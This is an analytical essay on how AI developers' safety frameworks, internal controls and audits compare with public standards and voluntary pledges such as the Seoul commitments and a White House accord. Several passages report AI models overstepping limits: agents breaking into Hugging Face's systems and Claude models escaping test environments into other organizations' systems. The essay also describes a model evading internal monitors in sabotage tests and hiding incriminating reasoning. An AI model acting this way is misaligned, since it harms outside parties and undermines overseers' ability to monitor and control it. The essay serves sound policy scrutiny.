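# Private safety controls, public standards and whether outsiders can verify what AI companies promise

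## What does an AI company publish about its safety controls, and what does it keep private?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. (California law defines the term more narrowly, based on computing power.) These companies commonly publish a safety framework, a policy that names the severe risks they test their models for, such as help with making biological weapons. The framework also states which test results will lead the company to act and what it will then do. A risk threshold is the level of capability or danger at which the company must strengthen its protections or halt.

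An AI company's internal controls are the procedures and technical measures that keep a risk within the company's limits. Examples include a rule that several people must approve access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run), software that monitors what a model does, and a committee that must approve a release. Companies describe their controls publicly in general terms, but they usually keep private the detailed inventory, called the control list, and most of the evidence that the controls work.

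A public standard is a published set of requirements that a company did not write alone, and it gives outsiders something to judge the company's practice against. An audit is an outside examination that compares a company's claims or practice with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The criteria matter as much as the auditor's access. If an auditor uses the company's own framework as the criterion, the audit may show that the company followed the framework without showing whether the framework is adequate.

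### How safety frameworks began

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December. The version history on Google DeepMind's page *The Frontier Safety Framework* begins on May 17, 2024. That same month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own. METR's latest count, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

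METR compared the twelve documents on nine elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven describe how they will protect model weights from theft, and nine set capability thresholds. Only eight give conditions under which they would stop developing a model. Seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, because a test that fails to do so can make the model look safer than it is. These figures count what companies have written and don't show whether they would follow it.

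The published policies also change. Anthropic's first policy defined "AI Safety Levels" and the protections each required, and the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the current version, 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), the company calls a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". It prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue, for instance that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The change makes compliance harder for outsiders to verify, because an inspector with enough access can check a list of controls but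 has to judge the strength of an argument, and much of the evidence for it is held inside the company.

### From a threshold to a decision

OpenAI's release of its model Astra in September 2026 shows how a framework works in practice. The rules come from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company has since said it will revise. OpenAI tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has a High threshold and a Critical one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical, whether or not it plans a release.

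A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

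In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. In further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took over the underlying computer. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

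The safeguards had to address both misuse by people and harmful, unauthorized actions by the model. To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added programs called classifiers that detect suspicious requests and answers, and at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. To catch unauthorized actions, it added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task. The company then judged that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and released Astra two days later.

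Under the framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In its posts on Astra between August 7 and September 3, OpenAI did not report what the group recommended or whether anyone disagreed. The company also decided both when Astra had reached the threshold and when its safeguards were good enough for work to continue. By the time it declared the threshold met, it had already restarted its large training run under new requirements. This was compatible with real caution, and OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. But a reader could not have worked out from the framework alone which activities would stop, or for how long.

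Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. They need explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

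### The layers of documents

A decision like the one on Astra leaves a trail of documents, and the more specific they are, the fewer people see them.

| Layer | What it holds | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The risks the company tests for, its thresholds, its planned responses and who decides | Everyone |
| System card | Tests, risks and safeguards for one model, published with the model | Everyone |
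| Risk report | A periodic assessment of the danger from the company's models and of how well its controls hold | The public, with redactions; senior decision-makers, some employees and sometimes outside reviewers, in full or nearly so |
| Control list | Each internal control in detail: what it covers, how it works, who runs it | The staff responsible; outsiders only by agreement |
| Raw evidence | Test transcripts, monitoring logs, incident records, code | The teams that produce it; outside evaluators for limited parts and periods |

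Risk reports are the newest layer of disclosure and fall between public and private. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and a system card with each new model. The risk report also covers some models in internal deployment, meaning the company uses them for its own work, whether or not it sells them. This matters because a model can do damage before any customer uses it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use, including evaluations of the monitoring and its limitations, but the table of contents identifies one of the models only as "Model 2".

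Anthropic has broad grounds for redacting, or removing, information before it publishes a report. It may do so to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public or protect someone's privacy. It promises to acknowledge each redaction and to try to give a brief reason, but warns that the reason will often be very general. At least 200 employees receive the complete report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive it under the policy, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. Employees who see the complete report provide a modest check on the public version, since they can object if it is misleading.

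A published summary can name a security control and leave the details to a private control list. For example, Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page an October 2024 description of security controls it planned or already had. One is the use of decoys, including fake model weights, to catch intruders. Publishing this shows readers that Anthropic had thought of decoys, but also alerts intruders that they exist. Where the decoys are and who answers the alarm belong on the private list. Anthropic described the overview as a balance between openness and protecting sensitive details.

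Since January 2026, California's law SB 53 has also required large frontier developers to publish a framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a compliance document for such laws alongside their voluntary policy. Anthropic describes its voluntary policy as its view of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI notes in its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so it helps to know which one a quoted promise comes from.

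### Four questions about a control

Discussions of AI safety often fail to separate four questions about a control: whether it exists, whether the company follows it, whether it works and whether it is enough. Each question needs different evidence, and a company can have a good answer to one and a poor answer to another.

Whether a control exists is the easiest thing to establish about it, but published text can leave even that in doubt. In its October 2024 overview, Anthropic describes controls it "plan[s] to implement" and says that many are already in place, but doesn't identify which. To find out whether a particular control is in place, someone would have to look at the system or at records of its use.

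A company can have a safety control without applying it everywhere it is needed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents and its largest training runs, but it acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It has since widened the coverage, which takes computing power estimated at about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. Such a large requirement gives any company a reason to monitor selectively, so companies that say they monitor their models should also publish a figure for coverage.

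Companies sometimes report their own lapses. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, but it judged the resulting risk to be minimal. These admissions are useful, but Anthropic itself decided what to look for and how serious the lapses were. Its current policy also provides for an outside review roughly once a year. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a clean result would show that Anthropic had followed its main procedures but not whether they reduced any risk.

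To learn whether a control works, someone has to try to defeat it. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past this layer, so the overall protection also depends on the classifiers and account checks around it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall, so it may rarely put the monitors to that test. But monitors are meant for the cases where a model does misbehave, so the sabotage tests are better evidence of how well they work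 than Astra's overall behavior is.

A test is more convincing when the company has set the measure of success beforehand. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays people who find weaknesses. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it declared the goal complete in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal was harder to change because it was public before the result was known, although Anthropic made the comparison itself.

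In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents were running a hacking test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it used at the time for its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI had controls that worked but was not running them in the environment where the agents did their damage.

No measurement settles whether a set of controls is enough. Two people could agree on every test result for Astra and still disagree about releasing it, because one may accept a risk that the other would refuse. OpenAI uses the word "sufficiently", and Anthropic asks for a "strong argument". Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. OpenAI wants developers to have structured safety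 documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would amount to a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called such cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

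## How do companies' own thresholds and controls compare with public standards?

Whether a company's safeguards are sufficient depends partly on the danger they must contain, and each company defines that danger for itself. Biological and chemical weapons allow the closest comparison because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for them and share much the same concern, that a model could supply the expertise an attacker lacks.

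### The biological and chemical thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each set a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version of the DeepMind policy, also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. It has a single "critical capability level" for all of them and, since April 2026, a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

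| Threshold | What triggers it | What the company must then do | Words that leave room for judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, including classifiers, access rules, bug bounties and security controls | "significantly help", "serious potential" for catastrophe |
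| Anthropic, new weapons | The model can stand in for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | "functionally substitute", "most likely vectors" |
| OpenAI, High | The model gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Have safeguards in place before release | "meaningful", "sufficiently minimized" |
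| OpenAI, Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the whole job without people | Have safeguards during development too | "highly dangerous", "sufficiently minimized" |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Protect the weights to Google's security level 2+ and approve a safety case before outside release | "severe scale", "acceptable" risk |

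None of these triggers specifies how much help is too much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a model doubled the share of novices who completed a hard laboratory task, from 5% to 10%, a reader of all three frameworks could not tell whether it had crossed a threshold. The vague wording isn't necessarily dishonest, since nobody has a good way to turn a test score into the probability of an attack, and Google admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". But the company that makes the judgment would also have to pay for the safeguards.

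The three companies also measure a model's help against different starting points. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A fixed starting point makes sense because, if companies compared each model with those already on the market, each might add only a little to the last and none would ever cross a threshold. However, when Google later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how weak their safeguards are. A Google model could therefore reach the critical level and still be released with lighter protection because a rival's model already posed a greater risk.

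Anthropic sets out two standards of protection for the same threshold. For new weapons, it recommends that the whole industry defend against even well-resourced attackers, with security roughly at level 4 of a five-level scale from RAND, a research organization. Anthropic itself promises only to apply protections at least as strong as those it already uses for known weapons. It acknowledges the difference and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

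RAND's scale is the closest thing to a public measure in any of these thresholds. Google's "2+" is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. But Google adopts RAND's goals without its list of concrete measures, and quotes RAND's caution that the list is neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Google may also accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate for other reasons, such as that others apply the same security to similar models. An auditor could check Google against RAND's list, but a failure would not show that Google had broken its framework. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the document, welcomes the 2+ level but finds that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. The framework's new governance section is one paragraph long and does not name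 the body that approves a release.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on tracking by the Midas Project, a watchdog, Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. The model was already public, and no independent body was responsible for deciding who was right.

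### What public standards specify

The public standards that AI companies most often cite would not have settled that dispute. They deal mainly with how an organization runs itself.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the arrangements an organization uses to direct its work on AI. Leaders must adopt a policy and assign responsibilities. Staff must assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, keep records, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 reference controls, and the organization may leave one out if it records why. An accredited certifier can examine the management system and issue a certificate. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had received one.

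The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance with no certification, organized under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. In a 2024 supplement on generative AI, NIST lists twelve risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and suggests actions against each. NIST says explicitly that the framework does not prescribe how much risk an organization should tolerate.

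SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession. An accountant tests a service company's controls against published criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months. SOC 2 is the closest match to a company's own list of controls. If a company says that two people must approve any access to its model weights, a SOC 2 auditor can check a sample of access records for both approvals. The auditor does not assess what a thief could do with the model.

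AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closest to testing the AI. The company insures AI agents and designed the standard for businesses that buy them. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society, including catastrophic misuse. Testers must repeatedly try to make the agent misbehave. A certificate applies to the agent as a product, but does not cover the training of the underlying model or the developer's internal deployment of it.

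A certificate for a management system is no evidence that a model is safe. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, leaves the tolerable level of risk to the organization. If two companies filter requests for help with biological weapons, one might tolerate missing one dangerous request in a thousand and the other one in ten. Both could conform to the standard if they wrote down their criteria, assigned an owner, ran the tests on schedule and corrected departures from the plan. A company also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. A certificate that covers only public products has no bearing on internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

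Management systems are still useful because they produce records and show who is responsible for what, and an auditor has little to examine without these. However, none of the four documents sets a level of biological capability at which a developer must add protection or stop. The companies' frameworks do try to set one, but each company writes its own threshold and judges whether it has been met.

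### How a company revises its own framework

A company can also rewrite its own policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version and a record of the changes by the day it takes effect. It has issued nine versions, five of them in 2026.

In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy so that its security standard for more dangerous models no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard, so anyone auditing the release would have checked it against the weaker requirement.

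The largest change was the February 2026 rewrite, in which Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that pausing was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It kept a narrower promise. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It later clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

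Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason for changing it. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

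In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had already argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Responding to the change, Gallagher argues that the old requirements failed because they applied only to Anthropic, not because they were wrong.

Both sides make valid points, and the two are compatible. Karnofsky's argument counts against letting a company assess itself at least as much as it counts against strict thresholds. A strict threshold tempts a company to misread its own tests, but an outside assessor who does not lose money when a model crosses the threshold has much less reason to misread them. The collective action problem is also a reason for a rule that binds all competitors, because without one each company makes its own allowance for rivals. Fortune (2025) reported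 that OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Experts were split over the revision, and several praised OpenAI for publishing an updated framework at all. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the update as bringing "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk.

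### The industry's plan for a standards body

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published an essay proposing a US-led standards body for AI. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that he modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and that the essay prompted talks among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about a body to test advanced models before deployment. The talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026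 or early in 2027, and are going ahead "without government oversight".

That last detail considerably weakens the comparison with FINRA, a private organization funded by fees from the brokerage firms it regulates. FINRA writes rules for these firms, examines them, and can fine or expel them. Federal law requires nearly all firms that deal with the public to join, so a broker that dislikes a ruling can't leave and keep trading. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. Without a law behind it, the new authority could not compel a developer to join, and it could impose only the penalties its members had agreed to accept.

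An obvious objection is that companies would write the rules by which others judge them. Gallagher raises it against company frameworks in general, which California's law and the EU's Code of Practice also build on, and compares them with accounting. In the United States, a nonprofit board of experts writes the accounting standards under SEC oversight, and few people would want a listed company to write the rules for its own audit. Because the founders are three large developers, the standard might also just describe what those three already do, leaving smaller rivals to bear the cost of matching it.

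There is still a case for letting industry write the standards. Companies know their systems best, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher largely accepts this about the technical details. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a way to use this expertise without leaving the decision to companies. The government would define the outcomes, and competing private bodies that it licenses and oversees would work out how to achieve them.

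A good rulebook would not be enough either. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do unless someone must be told about a failed check and someone must fix it. Otherwise, Bogen warned, evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise". The plan for the authority should therefore specify who can veto a rule, who learns of a failed test, and whether a member may release a model that fails.

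### Must evidence come before standards?

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks it may also be too early for anyone to write a good standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. The argument concerns loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape or undermine human authority. Reducing that risk durably will probably require shared technical standards for the whole industry. To discuss such standards, people need to know how large the risk is now, what each company does about it and how well that works. They don't know this, because the companies' statements are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. Good results on tests of a model's behavior are also hard to interpret, since training may simply have taught the model to do well on them.

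Cotra therefore wants investigators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could join the debate over standards. Readers could also tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one, which they can't do when the evaluator publishes only a verdict. Cotra's employer, METR, carries out such investigations, so the recommendation suits its interests, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

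When Google concludes that a model's remaining risk is "acceptable", no inspection could prove the statement false. The industry-wide limits that OpenAI proposed in late 2026 have the same problem. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before exceeding each limit, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI left open both the exact threshold and what a developer must do to pass.

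But Cotra's description doesn't fit every claim a company makes. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first version, and an evaluator with access to both could run the same attacks on each and count the failures. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher recounts, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model for coding, but because the limit was a number, anyone who saw the test result could tell that the model had exceeded it. That didn't show that half was a sensible limit, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

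The best reason to start audits now is that many useful questions about a company's conduct don't depend on a settled science of risk. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An auditor could have found the gap beforehand by comparing a list of the models that were running with a list of those under monitoring, without anyone having to agree on how likely a break-in was.

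Audits can also make vague claims more precise. Before a SOC 2 examination, managers must describe their system in writing and assert that its controls meet the criteria. A manager who must sign the statement "we monitor every training run in which a model can use tools" has a strong reason to find out whether it is true. Audits can therefore begin before all the evidence Cotra wants is available, because they can produce some of it. Company leaders say they favor an early start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes "establishing consensus safeguards today" and strengthening them with experience, and Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* includes testing and auditing among five principles for legislation. Their support is welcome but not disinterested, since a company may prefer an early audit against mild criteria to a later one against strict criteria.

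The main danger is criteria that are too easy to meet. Gallagher predicts that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its legal compliance document would probably find that it had, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to comply with. The public would then be worse informed than before if it heard only that Anthropic had passed an audit. Auditors can limit this damage by publishing the criterion, the sample they examined and the exceptions they found, and by drawing conclusions only about what they tested. Outsiders could use even a modest finding, such as "The company monitored 94% of its training runs between July and September", and could ask about the other 6%.

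## What have companies promised voluntarily, and who checks?

A company that writes the criteria for its own audit can make them easy to meet. A promise that several companies make together, in front of a government, is harder for any one of them to rewrite. Frontier developers have made two important voluntary promises of this kind. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. In Seoul, companies promised to publish limits on the risks they would take, but nobody is assigned to check that they stay within them. Under the White House accord, companies must bring in auditors, but the accord sets no risk limits and nobody has to publish what the auditors find.

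### The Seoul commitments

Nine of the original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, stressed that the signatories included companies from China and the Middle East. Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service.

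In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, companies agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Each framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close its models are to them. It should also take advice from "trusted actors", including, where appropriate, the government of the country where it is headquartered.

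A note to the text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but it doesn't specify who should be able to do so. If outsiders should be able to, several thresholds now in use fall short. For example, nobody outside Google can tell when expected harm reaches "severe scale".

The companies must also describe their mitigations, including security for the weights of unreleased models, and what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They may then continue only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can keep it there, they commit not to develop or deploy the model. This is the strongest promise in either pledge, but each company decides for itself whether it applies.

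The promise is also less firm than it looks, because the companies' approaches to all eight numbered paragraphs of the text "may evolve", provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. Anthropic published both when it dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. One could argue that the text allowed this, or that a promise not to build a model is a commitment and not an "approach", so the clause doesn't cover it. The wording supports the first reading, since the paragraph with the promise to stop is one of the eight. But the signatories appointed nobody to settle such questions, so a company that interprets the text in its own favor faces only criticism.

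Signatories had a mixed record even on publishing a framework. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that twelve of the twenty had published one. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

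Some of the twelve frameworks also lack parts the companies had promised. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, and no conditions for halting development or deployment in Cohere's. The lack of capability thresholds is not necessarily a breach, because the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on other things, such as estimates of risk, but the lack of halting conditions is harder to excuse.

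### What the Seoul signatories may withhold

The companies promised to be open with the public about how they carry out these duties, except where publishing information would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The quoted words could apply to both exceptions or only to the commercial one.

The difference matters for security controls. Suppose a company considers publishing the share of its training runs that it monitors. The figure might help an attacker slightly by confirming that some runs go unmonitored, but it would help the public a good deal. The company may keep the figure secret if any increase in risk justifies secrecy, but it should probably publish if it has to weigh the risk against the benefit.

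A company clearly has to weigh interests before it withholds commercial secrets. It needs a reason to think that disclosure would harm the company more than it would benefit the public, so the presence of intellectual property isn't enough. The test is demanding as written, but the company applies it alone, and the text doesn't require it to tell readers that it has left something out.

A company "should still" share what it keeps from the public in more detail with trusted actors, including its home government or a body that the government appoints, "as appropriate". This is sensible, because a control list that would be dangerous on a website might be quite safe with a government testing institute. But the company has a lot of discretion over what is appropriate and whom to trust. Other governments have no particular claim to the information, even if their citizens use the model. A government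 that does receive it has no duty under the commitments to act on it or to tell the public whether it was reassuring.

Finally, the companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess their models' risks, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them, so a company could comply by reporting that no outsiders are involved.

Governments had already had trouble getting access that companies had promised voluntarily. At the earlier summit at Bletchley Park, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a late April 2024 Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British technology department replied that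 the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who wrote a report on AI safety for the summit, was pleased with the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", as quoted by Tech Monitor.

### The four layers of the White House accord

The White House accord is two pages long, including a page for signatures. Donald Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed in Seoul, did not sign this one. The accord calls for each company to set up "four layers of controls and audits". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes each layer. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.

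The first layer is the company's internal controls, which should monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during both training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this wording with incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents during their own tests.

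The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that the company fixes any problems. The team would be of little use if the same people ran the controls. The accord lists the two groups separately among those who report to the board, but has no rule requiring them to be separate.

In the third layer, the company brings in an independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work as intended. In the fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

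Listed companies check their accounts in a similar way. Managers run financial controls, internal auditors and an outside firm test them, and a committee of directors oversees the work. The arrangement partly answers Miranda Bogen's worry that nobody would have to act on a failed check, because the board committee must be told of the failure and make sure the company fixes it. But everyone who must be told works for the company, sits on its board or is under contract to it.

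The words "as intended" limit what the auditor can find. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. An auditor who asked only whether OpenAI's monitors were working as intended might have passed them, since OpenAI had not meant them to cover that model. The auditor could have asked a better question under the first layer, which also calls on companies to ensure that their models do not hack other systems. The accord sets no such outcome for biological and chemical threats. A company must monitor for them, but the text sets no threshold at which it must add protection or stop.

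An auditor could use the Seoul commitments to fill part of this gap. All six companies behind the accord have published a safety framework, so an auditor could test each company's controls against its own framework. Outsiders could then read the criteria, though the result would still depend on the quality of the framework. Nvidia's, for example, has no capability thresholds.

### The December deadlines

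The accord set no deadlines, but on December 3, 2026, the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. (SpaceX has replaced xAI on the list of companies.) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the schedule. By December 31, 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance with the accord.

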